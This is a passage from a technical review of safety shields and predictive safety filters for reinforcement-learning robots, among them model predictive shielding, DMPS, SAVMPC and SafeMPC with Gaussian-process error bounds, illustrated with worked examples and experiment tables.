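2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the safe region in time and stays in allowed states on the way, the real robot carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, the real robot carries out the backup controller's action for one step.

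As with the robot arm, the check runs again at the next step, so a failed check does not always bring the robot to a stop.

For the braking car, the backup controller is full braking, and the safe region is the set of states where the car is stationary and clear of the obstacle. The shield would permit a first action of −3 m/s² but would replace coasting with full braking.

The proof shows by induction that, at every step, the backup controller can bring the robot to the safe region within N steps while passing only through allowed states. This holds at the start because the robot starts inside the safe region. It still holds after a permitted action because the shield has just simulated the way back, and after a backup action because the robot has moved one step along a route that leads to the safe region.

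The computing time per decision grows only linearly with N, and if a check runs out of time, the shield can count it as failed. However, the proof requires an exact model and deterministic robot motion.

### Building the backup controller

Bastani builds the backup controller from two parts. One is a linear controller that holds the robot steady near a balanced position. To find the safe region around that position, the method uses a function V that measures how far the robot is from balance. If V never rises under this controller anywhere in the set where V ≤ ε, a robot in that set can never leave it. An optimiser searches for the largest ε that meets this condition and for which every state in the set is allowed.

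When the robot is further from balance, a recovery policy steers it back. This policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and it doesn't need to be proven to work, because the shield rejects the learner's action if the recovery fails in simulation. A poor recovery policy therefore reduces performance without making the robot less safe.

Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was perfectly safe without the shield and earned more reward than with it. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's safety fell to almost zero, while the shielded policy remained 100% safe. The paper defines safety as the share of visited states that are safe, but the near-zero figure is probably the share of whole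 runs that were safe, because the first 200 steps alone should have kept the share of safe states at 20% or more.

A shield without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the safe region. These tests used policies that had finished training, so they don't show how the shield affects exploration. The safe region came from a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion, and Bastani acknowledges that the proof does not strictly cover this case.

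### Random disturbances

With random disturbances, one simulation is no longer enough to determine whether the backup controller will succeed. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the controller many times and fit a box around the simulated states at each time step. The check passes if every box lies within the allowed states and the last box lies within the safe region.

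For a robot with four state variables, the paper's formula requires about 630,000 simulations to ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that the box for one time step will contain the real robot at least 99% of the time. The experiments used 1,500, for which the formula ensures containment only about 84% of the time. To save time, the researchers also calculated the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They acknowledge that such shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without shortcuts, the theorem covers each time step separately and does not limit the risk over a whole run.

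The measured results were better than the theory suggests. The robust shield was safe in every run on a cart-pole and on two simulated vehicles among random obstacles, while the original shield was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%. The team also compared a backup controller that planned with the robot's full nonlinear equations with one that used a linear approximation. The nonlinear controller could recover the pole from more positions, so the shield intervened less often.

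### Searching for a way back

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, doesn't test one backup controller. It searches for any sequence of actions that leads back to the safe region. If u_L is the learner's action and u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} are the planned actions, the filter chooses the plan that minimises

‖u_L − u₀‖,

the distance between the learner's action and the first planned action, subject to these constraints:

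| Constraint | What it does |
|---|---|
| x₀ = current state | starts the plan where the robot is |
| xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | makes the plan follow the model f |
| xᵢ ∈ X | keeps every planned state allowed |
| uᵢ ∈ U | respects the limits of the motors |
| (xᵢ, uᵢ) ∈ Z | keeps the plan where the model is reliable |
| x_N ∈ S | ends the plan in the safe region |

If some plan begins with the learner's action, the minimum is zero and the robot takes that action unchanged. Otherwise, it takes the closest action from which a way back exists. This makes the filter a form of action projection, unlike model predictive shielding, which is a form of action replacement.

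At the next step, a new plan of full length may not exist. The filter then searches for a plan one step shorter, which always exists because the rest of the previous plan is one. If this keeps happening, the plans shrink until the robot is in the safe region, where a known controller takes over.

The two methods give different results when the robot can no longer brake in time but can still swerve. Suppose the learner's action would leave a robot 0.8 metres from a post and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction. Braking in a straight line takes 1 metre, so a shield that uses braking as its backup rejects the action. But in the 0.4 seconds it would take to reach the post, the robot can move 0.16 metres sideways. If it needs only 0.1 metres to clear the post and has room to stop beyond it, the search finds this route and allows the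 action.

The search takes more computing time than a fixed backup. Over 20 steps, a fixed backup needs 20 evaluations of the model. A solver that takes 30 rounds to find a plan needs about 600, plus the derivatives it uses to improve the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger report that their solver kept up with 20 decisions a second on a simulated pendulum, but they give no solving times. A solver can also miss a plan that exists. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that such solvers often fail when several obstacles impose strict limits at once.

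### Leaving room for model errors

If the model is slightly wrong, the robot drifts from its plan, and the rest of the plan may no longer satisfy the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later steps of the plan. As a planned step comes closer, its limit loosens, which leaves room for the error that has occurred in the meantime. The limits at step i shrink by the fraction

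εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε sets the size of the first reduction and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. With the pendulum's values, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits are 2% tighter at the first step and 38% tighter at the twentieth.

The uncertain version also replaces the fixed set Z with a limit on the model's predicted error, so the robot can move into less familiar states as its data improve. The theorem gives a high-probability guarantee for the whole run, provided the plan has a solution at the start and the model error is small enough. A small enough error provably exists for every choice of ε, but for the pendulum the researchers chose the values by trial in simulation.

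The pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. Its motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the learner had to build up momentum. Each plan had to end with the pendulum hanging nearly still. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of motion, without a violation. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner broke the limits. The test used one simulated machine with two state variables, so it provides little evidence about larger robots.

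Small deviations beyond the assumed error can still leave the filter without a solution. For this case, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation problem in *Predictive control barrier functions*. This problem penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and they prove that it steers the robot back to states in which the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses filters whose model is a neural network.

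### When the backup ignores the task

A backup controller that only brakes will stop a robot in front of an obstacle even when there is a clear way round. The learner may then propose the same move, and the shield will stop it again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) found in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that interventions often became more frequent as training went on, because the learner explored less and headed straight for the goal when obstacles were in the way.

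Choosing the safe action closest to the learner's does not necessarily help, since that action may lead into the same dead end. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that shields that wait until the last moment to intervene can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe states or get stuck there. In navigation experiments by Dawood and colleagues, for example, a carefully tuned predictive shield prevented every collision among pillars and L-shaped walls, but in the two harder environments its robot reached fewer goals than any of the others.

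Banerjee and colleagues measure this loss of reward as recovery regret. For each state in which the shield intervenes, they take the best total reward still possible and subtract the best total possible after the backup's action. Recovery regret is the average of these differences over the states the robot visits, counting states that need no intervention as zero.

### Recovering while making progress

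Their method, Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS), keeps Bastani's check but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner then looks for the sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards during the plan and Q is the learner's own estimate of the total reward from its last state onwards. Every state in the plan must be one from which the original backup controller can reach the safe region. The robot carries out the first action and checks again at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the original backup takes over, so the safety proof still holds. DMPS plans only when the learner's action fails, whereas the controller SafeMPC plans the task and the return together at every step.

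The estimate Q accounts for what happens after a short plan ends. If two routes round an obstacle look equally good for five steps, but one then leads through a puddle that reduces the reward, Q can lead the planner to choose the dry one.

The regret bound follows from the same formula. Suppose Q is wrong by at most B for any state the robot could reach in n steps. The planner's estimate of any plan's value is then off by at most Bγⁿ. It may overestimate the plan it chooses and underestimate the best one, so the regret is at most 2Bγⁿ, plus any loss from an incomplete search. With unlimited search, this bound shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the plan gets longer.

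The bound shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer, but this can be slow. With a typical γ of 0.99, a five-step plan reduces the bound by only 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. Better estimates of Q are likely to matter more than longer plans. The proof also assumes that the planner can choose the best route. If that route passes through states from which the original backup would crash, as in the example with the post, the planner must reject it no matter how many steps ahead it plans.

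The team compared DMPS with ordinary model predictive shielding (MPS) on 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs each. On the five tasks without moving obstacles, neither shield needed to intervene after training. In most of the other tasks, the goal lay behind rotating circular walls with narrow gaps. The table shows averages per episode of up to 500 steps.

| Task | Interventions, MPS | Interventions, DMPS | Reward, MPS | Reward, DMPS |
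|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, robot that can accelerate in any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall, robot that can accelerate in any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick rotating walls, robot that can accelerate in any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two-wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

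Across all eight tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS intervened 76% less often. Three learners that relied on penalties or cost limits instead of a shield earned negative rewards on all eight, because they learned to stay away from the goal as well as the obstacles.

These gains depend on a perfect model, including the exact movement of every wall. Planning took 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised code, which adds up to 42 seconds per episode for the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles. The time for a thorough search also grows exponentially with plan length. On the task with two thick walls, one-step plans did much worse than five-step plans, while nine-step plans sped up learning but led to the same final performance as five-step plans.

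### Intervening earlier, or less strictly

Jin and colleagues designed a shield for grid worlds that intervenes before the robot reaches the edge of the safe states. It checks whether the learner's policy would remain safe for the next N steps. If not, it simulates many moves with the safety corrections switched on and updates a temporary copy of the learner's reward estimates. The robot then uses this copy to choose its action, and a final check still replaces any unsafe action. In their experiments, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path.

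Dawood and colleagues relax the constraints instead. Their shield replaces the required minimum distance from each obstacle with a penalty that grows as the robot approaches. A second learner uses laser distance measurements to adjust the weight of each penalty. It loses reward for collisions, for getting stuck, and for overriding the first learner's actions, especially when obstacles are far away. Its inputs don't include the goal's location, and adding it increased collisions.

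In training runs of a million steps, this shield kept collisions near zero, while some unshielded learners had up to 200. Learners using it also reached more goals than those using the tuned shield in the harder environments. The trained policies then steered a real wheeled robot among obstacles. Without strict distance limits, however, the shield gives no hard guarantee of safety, and the second learner has to experience some collisions to learn from them.

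### Planning without a description of safe states

All these methods need an engineer to specify which states are allowed. On rough ground, it may be hard to say in advance which combinations of speed and slope will flip a robot, even if a simulator can reproduce the accident. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) replaces this specification with the assumption that a robot can never leave an unsafe state. So if the current state is safe and a planner can find a way back to it from the next state, the next state must be safe too.

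Pflueger and Everett's SAVMPC method looks for a way back by trying random sequences of actions in the simulator. Random sequences almost never return to exactly the same point, so it accepts a plan that ends within a chosen distance, or tolerance, of the current state. A smaller tolerance makes the check more cautious. In a test with 15 obstacles and about 3 million checks, SAVMPC wrongly rejected about 9% of moves at a tolerance of 0.075 and 1% at 0.15. It never approved an unsafe move, although Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance makes such errors more likely.

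SAVMPC also protected learners during training. On a cart-pole task, the unprotected learner violated the constraint in 77.3% of episodes. With SAVMPC, the learner never violated it, and its final reward was within 1% of the reward achieved with a shield that knew the true constraint. In a navigation task with a sinkhole, SAVMPC again prevented all violations. The final reward was 843 with SAVMPC, 782 with the shield that knew the true constraint, and 959 for the unprotected learner.

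When SAVMPC could not verify any proposed action, it ended the episode and reset the simulation. A real robot would have to retrace its steps using the stored return plans, each of which may miss its target slightly. The central assumption, that an action is safe if the robot can undo it, also fails for many accidents. A robot that bumps into a person can usually back away, so the collision would pass the check unless the simulator treats contact as irreversible. Conversely, SAVMPC would reject a harmless move that the robot cannot undo, such as rolling down a ramp too steep to climb.

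## Returning to a safe region with a learned model: SafeMPC

Bastani's shield needs an exact model, which few robots have. An engineer may know a robot's equations of motion but not the friction in its joints or the weight of its load, which the robot can only learn by moving. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, designed SafeMPC, a controller that learns the missing part of the model from data. At every step, it also plans a way back to a safe region, with enough margin to cover the learned model's possible errors. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) extended the method to reinforcement learning tasks in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*.

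The "MPC" in SafeMPC stands for model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and plans again at the next step.

### A known part and an unknown part

SafeMPC splits the robot's motion into two functions:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ),

where xₜ is the state and uₜ the action at step t. The engineer supplies h, and g is whatever h gets wrong. In the pendulum tests, for example, h ignored friction and assumed too light a pendulum, so g had to make up for both. The function g is unknown but fixed, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

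The engineer also supplies a backup controller and a safe region. For a car, the backup might be a simple controller that holds the car near the middle of its lane at low speed, and the safe region would be the states from which it can do so. The 2018 version requires the backup controller to keep the robot inside the safe region, while the 2019 version lets the robot leave as long as it stays in allowed states. The robot can also collect its first data in the safe region, because the backup controller works there however poor the learned model is.

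The aim is a high-probability guarantee for the whole run:

P(every state is allowed and every action is within the motors' limits, at all times) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 1%, at least 99 robots in 100 would never violate a constraint, however long they ran. Many controllers based on Gaussian processes only limit the risk at each step, which offers much less protection over a long run.

### How wrong the learned model can be

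After each step, the robot compares the state it reached with the prediction from h. The differences are noisy measurements of g, and a Gaussian process turns them into a best estimate μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every combination z of state and action. The engineer first chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which expresses how closely the values of g at two points are related. After a single measurement at z₁ with noise level λ, the uncertainty at any other point is

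σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + λ²).

If k(z, z) = 1 everywhere and λ = 0.1, the standard deviation at the measured point falls from 1 to 0.1. At a point where k(z, z₁) is only 0.5, it falls to 0.87. The model's uncertainty is therefore small near its data and larger elsewhere, so the planner can use it to determine where a larger margin is needed.

A standard deviation isn't yet a guarantee. Koller and colleagues use a theorem which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

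|μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

for every z and after any number of measurements, if

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here B is an upper limit on the norm of g, which measures how complex g is relative to the kernel. The term γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about g, and for many common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of measurements. With B = 1, λ = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 1%, β is 2.3. Requiring more confidence by reducing δ to 0.01% raises β only to 2.6, whereas weakening the assumption about g by raising B to 10 instead raises β to 11.3.

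The probability δ covers only unlucky measurement noise, because the theorem doesn't treat g as random. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which uses the same kind of bound to tune robot controllers, points out that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the function, as long as its norm stays below the limit.

### How the uncertainty grows in one step

This bound is enough to predict one step from a known state. Returning to the safe region usually takes several steps, and after the first step the robot's exact state is uncertain. SafeMPC therefore predicts a set of possible states, represented as an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with a centre p and a matrix Q that sets its size and shape.

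To predict the next ellipsoid, SafeMPC approximates h by a straight line (or flat surface) through the centre and g by the constant μ at the centre. The resulting error in each state variable is at most

βσ + L_g ℓ + ½ L_h ℓ²,

where ℓ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The first term is the uncertainty of the learned model at the centre. The second allows for g being different elsewhere in the ellipsoid, and L_g, a Lipschitz constant, limits how quickly it can change. The third covers the curvature of h, and L_h limits how quickly the slope of h can change.

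The straight-line approximation turns an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q into another with shape matrix AQAᵀ, where A is the matrix of slopes. The approximation errors form a box because each state variable has its own error limit. SafeMPC encloses this box in a second ellipsoid and adds the two ellipsoids. The sum is generally not an ellipsoid, so SafeMPC encloses it in a third. The robot's true next state must lie inside this third ellipsoid, but each enclosure adds states the robot can't reach. With four state variables, even the smallest ellipsoid around a box has almost five times the box's volume.

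### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a robot moves along a line and its known model is h = x + u, with positions in metres. The learned model's uncertainty βσ is 0.1 everywhere and L_g is 0.2. The known model has no curvature, so the third error term is zero, and in one dimension an ellipsoid is just an interval, so the enclosures add nothing. If the interval extends r metres to each side of its centre, its radius after the next step is

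r + 0.2r + 0.1 = 1.2r + 0.1.

The robot's current position is known, so the interval's radius starts at zero and grows to 0.1, 0.22, 0.364 and 0.537 metres over four steps. If the safe region extends 0.4 metres to each side of the origin, the interval after three steps fits inside it as long as the interval's centre is within 0.036 metres of the origin. After four steps, the interval is wider than the region and cannot fit.

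This calculation assumes that the robot carries out a fixed list of actions without looking at where it is. A real robot would notice that it had drifted and correct for it. SafeMPC includes such corrections in the plan by using actions of the form

u = k + K(x − p),

where k is the planned action and K is a feedback gain. With K = −0.5, a robot that finds itself 0.1 metres to the right of the predicted centre moves 0.05 metres further left than planned. The known model then halves every deviation. The correction also has a small cost, because g depends on the action and the action now varies. The distance ℓ becomes r√(1 + 0.5²), or 1.118r, and the next radius is

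0.5r + 0.2 × 1.118r + 0.1 ≈ 0.724r + 0.1.

The radius now grows to 0.1, 0.172, 0.225 and 0.263, and it never exceeds 0.362. Every later interval fits in the safe region if its centre is close enough to the origin.

Feedback also uses some of the motor's range. If the robot can move at most 1 metre per step and the interval has a radius of 0.2 metres, the planner must reserve 0.1 metres for corrections. The table shows the greatest distance from which the robot could still plan a return, assuming its best estimate of g is zero everywhere.

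| Steps to return | Radius without feedback | Greatest distance | Radius with feedback | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 m | 1.30 m | 0.100 m | 1.30 m |
| 2 | 0.220 m | 2.18 m | 0.172 m | 2.18 m |
| 3 | 0.364 m | 3.04 m | 0.225 m | 3.04 m |
| 4 | 0.537 m | no plan | 0.263 m | 3.89 m |

For short returns, the reserve cancels out the improvement in accuracy, but feedback makes longer returns possible. Each further step lets the robot move at least another 0.8 metres away. If the feedback gain is too strong, the robot overcorrects. With K = −2, deviations grow by 45% per step even before the planner adds the 0.1. Koller and colleagues fixed the gains in advance because optimising them along with the plan seemed numerically difficult and slow.

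The 2019 version adds a second way to predict the ellipsoids. It uses the slope of the learned estimate μ as well as its value, and it bounds how quickly the uncertainty σ changes instead of how quickly g does. In the example, the estimate is flat and the uncertainty is constant, so the radius grows by only 0.1 per step even without feedback, and a four-step return just fits. This method also needs Lipschitz constants only for functions the engineer can inspect, so it doesn't require L_g, the constant for the unknown function g.

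### A plan that must end in the safe region

At each step, SafeMPC looks for actions u₀, …, u_{T−1} that minimise a cost J, subject to these conditions:

- R₀ contains only the current state.
- Rₜ₊₁ is the ellipsoid that the method predicts from Rₜ and uₜ.
- Every ellipsoid Rₜ before the last lies within the allowed states.
- Every action, including its feedback correction, stays within the motors' limits.
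- The last ellipsoid, R_T, lies within the safe region.

The last condition is the terminal constraint.

The solver can check whether an ellipsoid satisfies a constraint with a single formula, because the allowed states and the safe region have flat boundaries. For a boundary of the form a·x ≤ b, the whole ellipsoid is on the correct side if

a·p + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends towards the boundary. For the robot on a line with a wall at 3 metres, the formula requires the centre plus the radius to be at most 3.

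SafeMPC's constraints resemble those of Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, but the filter is designed to stay close to an action proposed by a separate learner, while SafeMPC computes the action itself.

### What happens when the solver finds no plan

As with the predictive safety filter, the solver may not find a new full-length plan at the next step, because there may be no action that keeps the entire ellipsoid in the safe region for the extra step.

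SafeMPC stores its last successful plan. If the solver fails, the robot takes the next action from that plan, and SafeMPC adds a backup action to the end. A three-step plan (u₀, u₁, u₂) becomes (u₁, u₂, backup) after one failure and (u₂, backup, backup) after two. If the solver keeps failing, the robot reaches the safe region, where the backup controller takes over until the solver finds a new plan.

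The safety proof first assumes that the bound |μ − g| ≤ βσ holds at every point and after every measurement. The robot's true state then always lies inside the predicted ellipsoids, and safety follows by induction. The robot starts in the safe region, and at every later step either a new plan or the rest of the stored one leads back there through allowed states.

The assumption fails with probability at most δ, and the rest of the proof is deterministic. Because this bound covers all measurements and all points at once, a longer run doesn't add to the risk, and the permitted risk doesn't have to be divided among the steps, as it would with a union bound.

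In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) criticise SafeMPC for not guaranteeing that a new plan will exist at each step. The stored plan still keeps the robot safe, so this mainly affects performance. A robot whose solver often fails will repeatedly abandon its task to return to the safe region.

### Planning the task and the return together

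The cost J could describe the task, but the ellipsoids are a poor guide to what will probably happen because they are designed to include the worst case. The task may also need a longer plan than the return to the safe region does. Koller and colleagues give the example of a racing driver approaching a bend. To judge how steering now will affect the speed after the bend, the driver has to look much further ahead than for an emergency stop.

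SafeMPC therefore makes two plans at once. The task plan covers H steps and uses an ordinary probabilistic prediction, which describes each future state with a bell curve. The return plan covers T steps and uses the ellipsoids. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the robot takes the action that is best for its task among those from which it can provably return.

A simpler design would plan the task first and then take the safe action closest to the planned one. Koller and colleagues show how this can fail with a robot that moves between whole-number positions. At each step it can move by −1, 0 or +1, and negative positions are forbidden. Position −1 would earn 2 points per step, position 1 earns 1 point, and all other positions earn nothing. From position 0, the task planner proposes −1. The closest safe action is 0, so the robot stays at position 0 forever, although a move of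 +1 would take it to the best allowed position. A planner that considers the task and the return to the safe region together can choose only 0 or +1, so it picks +1.

The cost function in the 2019 tests also encourages the robot to explore. It levels off far from the goal, so an uncertain outcome there can raise the cost only slightly but might lower it a lot by bringing the robot much closer.

### The pendulum tests

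Koller and colleagues first tested whether SafeMPC could gather useful data about a simulated pendulum that it had to keep near upright. The model started with 25 measurements from the safe region. The experiment set no explicit limits on the pendulum's angle or speed, but every plan had to end in the safe region around the upright position, which kept the pendulum from falling.

In the first test, the researchers could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. SafeMPC chose the state and action where its model was least certain, as long as a return plan existed. The researchers compared return plans of one to five steps and calculated how much information the measurements gave about g.

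Four-step returns gave the best results. With one-step returns, the pendulum could only go one step beyond the safe region, and there was soon little left to learn there. With five-step returns, the last ellipsoid was so large that few plans passed the check at first. Shorter returns worked better early on, when the model was still poor, and longer ones worked better later. The researchers suggest changing the length during operation, which would suit this pattern, but they did not test it.

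In the second test, the pendulum moved continuously for 200 steps. Four-step returns again gave the best results, with five-step returns slightly behind. Three-step and four-step returns had provided similar amounts of information after 50 steps, and the advantage of four steps appeared only later. Adding a five-step task plan, here aimed at gathering information, helped at every return length except one step. These results compare settings of one method on a system with two state variables. The safety theorem does not guarantee that such a learner will explore enough to do its task well.

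### The cart-pole tests

The second machine was a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole from −2 to 2.6 metres along a rail. The rail ended at 3 metres, so the cart could overshoot by only 0.4 metres, and the pole was not allowed to fall to the horizontal. The learner started with no data and trained for 8 episodes of 50 steps. The team repeated this 6 times, for a total of 48 episodes for each setting.

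The baseline was a form of cautious MPC, which also learns with a Gaussian process and leaves a margin for uncertainty. It had the task plan but no return plan, safe region or stored plan to fall back on. It judged the risk at each step with the bell-curve approximation. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approximation can't represent two separate likely outcomes, and that its simplest form can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.

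| Length of task plan | Cautious MPC: failed episodes | Cautious MPC: cost | SafeMPC: failed episodes | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 281.88 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 164.26 | 0% | 661.04 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 153.16 | 0% | 163.42 |

SafeMPC used two-step returns in this comparison. The cost is based on the cart's squared distance from the goal, summed over the final episode and averaged over successful runs. The published formula multiplies the squared distance by 0.1, but the table seems to omit this factor, because no cart on the rail could reach a cost of 1,000 with it. Without the factor, a cart that never left its starting point would have a cost of about 1,080.

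With a five-step task plan, SafeMPC was safe but may have achieved almost nothing. With 15 steps, it had no failures, and its cost was only 7% higher than cautious MPC's. The true gap may be smaller, because the average leaves out the episodes in which cautious MPC crashed.

Koller and colleagues explain the failures of cautious MPC differently depending on the number of steps it planned ahead. With five steps, its predictions didn't cover the later consequences of its actions. With 15 steps, the solver often seemed unable to find a solution, and the controller had no earlier plan to fall back on. A stored plan alone might therefore have prevented some of the failures. SafeMPC differs from the baseline in its ellipsoids, its terminal constraint and its stored plan, and the test removed all three together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

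The 0% failure rate also comes from only 48 episodes. If the episodes were independent, a true failure rate of up to 6% would still be consistent with zero failures at 95% confidence.

Without a task plan, the cart never found a reasonable strategy. With a 15-step task plan, costs fell fairly steadily over the episodes when the return plan had one or two steps, but fluctuated when it had three or four. The researchers suspect that longer return plans allowed bolder manoeuvres, after which the controller more often had to abandon the task and recover.

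### Where the tests depart from the theorem

The theorem requires β to be calculated from the formula, but the experiments fixed it at 2 because the calculated value can be very conservative. If the error of a single prediction is normally distributed, a margin of two standard deviations contains it about 95% of the time, but the proof requires all predictions to be within their margins at once.

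*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested the same shortcut on 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula above gives a β of at least 10. With β fixed at 2, some functions went outside their predicted range, and some of these errors led to safety violations. The test involved parameter tuning rather than motion planning, but it used the same kind of bound. Scampicchio and colleagues describe bounds with a factor chosen by judgement as very useful in practice. That may be true of performance, but a factor chosen this way no longer supports a stated δ.

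Using the formula doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to supply B, the limit on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the assumption that this limit is known a severe limitation and reports that a wrong limit leads to significant safety violations. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) argues that B, unlike a hand-picked β, has a concrete meaning as a measure of how complex the unknown function is. But its example sets B to 3 by adding a margin to the true norm of 2, which an engineer with a real robot wouldn't know.

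*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data instead. The estimate's probabilistic guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function follows the same distribution as the norms of functions the algorithm generates at random. Engineers may find this assumption no easier to check than a value for B.

The Lipschitz constants raise a similar problem. According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), tight values are rarely available for learned systems, and methods that estimate them generally can't guarantee that the estimate is high enough. If the true L_g in the one-dimensional example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the radius after three steps could reach 0.436 metres, and a plan that passed the check could end outside the safe region.

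The backup controller also had an unrealistic advantage in the 2019 tests, because the researchers designed it from the true equations of the pendulum and the cart, which the learner was not supposed to know. In 2018 they designed the controller from the approximate model, but still derived the pendulum's safe region from the true system. On a real robot, engineers would have to find a controller and a safe region that work despite their uncertainty about g. Koller and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that this is difficult for general systems.

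The theorem also assumes that the robot knows its state exactly when it plans. Koller and colleagues explain that the first ellipsoid can instead contain every state the robot might be in. This is straightforward, but in the one-dimensional example without feedback, a position error of only 5 centimetres increases the radius after three steps from 0.364 to 0.450 metres, which rules out three-step returns.

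### Predictions that stay tight for longer

The ellipsoids grow quickly partly because SafeMPC treats the model error at each step as if it were independent of earlier errors. The function g is fixed, so if it pushes the robot to the left in one state, it will do so every time the robot is in that state. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a number that starts at 1 and either doubles at every step or never changes. After two steps it must be 4 or 1. A method that predicts one step at a time also allows 2, because it allows the rule to change between steps.

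Lew and Pavone applied SafeMPC's ellipsoids to a simple simulated system with four state variables. The method worked well over short horizons but became too cautious over longer ones, even with the true Lipschitz constant. Prajapat and colleagues found the same problem on a simulated car, where the ellipsoids grew exponentially. They were extremely large within 14 steps (0.84 seconds) and, over longer periods, too large for the computer to handle. Scampicchio and colleagues also call the method overly cautious, though rigorous and practical to compute.

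Prajapat and colleagues avoid most of this growth by drawing many complete functions from the Gaussian process, each a possible version of g. They simulate the whole plan with each function and require every resulting trajectory to be safe. If they draw enough functions, at least one will probably be close to the true g everywhere. For example, if one function in ten were close enough, the chance of 70 draws all missing would be 0.06%. A small margin around each trajectory covers the remaining difference and any disturbances. As the robot moves, the controller discards functions that are inconsistent with its observations, which lets the team prove that a new plan will exist at every step.

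With up to 20 million sampled functions, the predictions for the car stayed tight enough for a 51-step lane change. A simulated pendulum needed only 70 functions for a 99.9% guarantee. But one round of the solver took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, while the pendulum needed a new action every 15 milliseconds. The method still requires a limit on the norm of g.

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals to calculate guaranteed reachable sets while the robot is moving. This reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation, and the controller also drove a real model racecar without a crash. Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC only in simulation, but they expected that carefully optimised code could run it in real time.

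## Exploring enough while staying safe: guarantees on what is learned

SafeMPC's safety theorem would also hold for a pendulum that never left its safe region and so learned almost nothing. To rule this out, researchers must also prove something about learning. They can show that after finitely many measurements, the robot knows its dynamics to a chosen accuracy wherever it could safely go. A robot with a task may not need to know that much, so they can instead show that its policy ends up close to the best one it could have reached safely.

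### How the known recoverable states expand

Suppose a rover drives along a straight track and tips over if the slope exceeds 10 degrees. It is slow enough to stop anywhere and can reverse the way it came, so a position is recoverable if the track is safe all the way there. The slopes ahead are unknown, except that the slope is known to change by at most 2 degrees per metre. The rover's sensor measures the slope under its wheels to within half a degree.

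At the start, the sensor reads 2 degrees. The true slope could be as high as 2.5 degrees, and it would take at least 3.75 metres to reach 10 degrees, so the rover can safely drive that far and measure again.

| Position | Measured slope | Highest possible slope | Track certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2° | 2.5° | 3.75 m |
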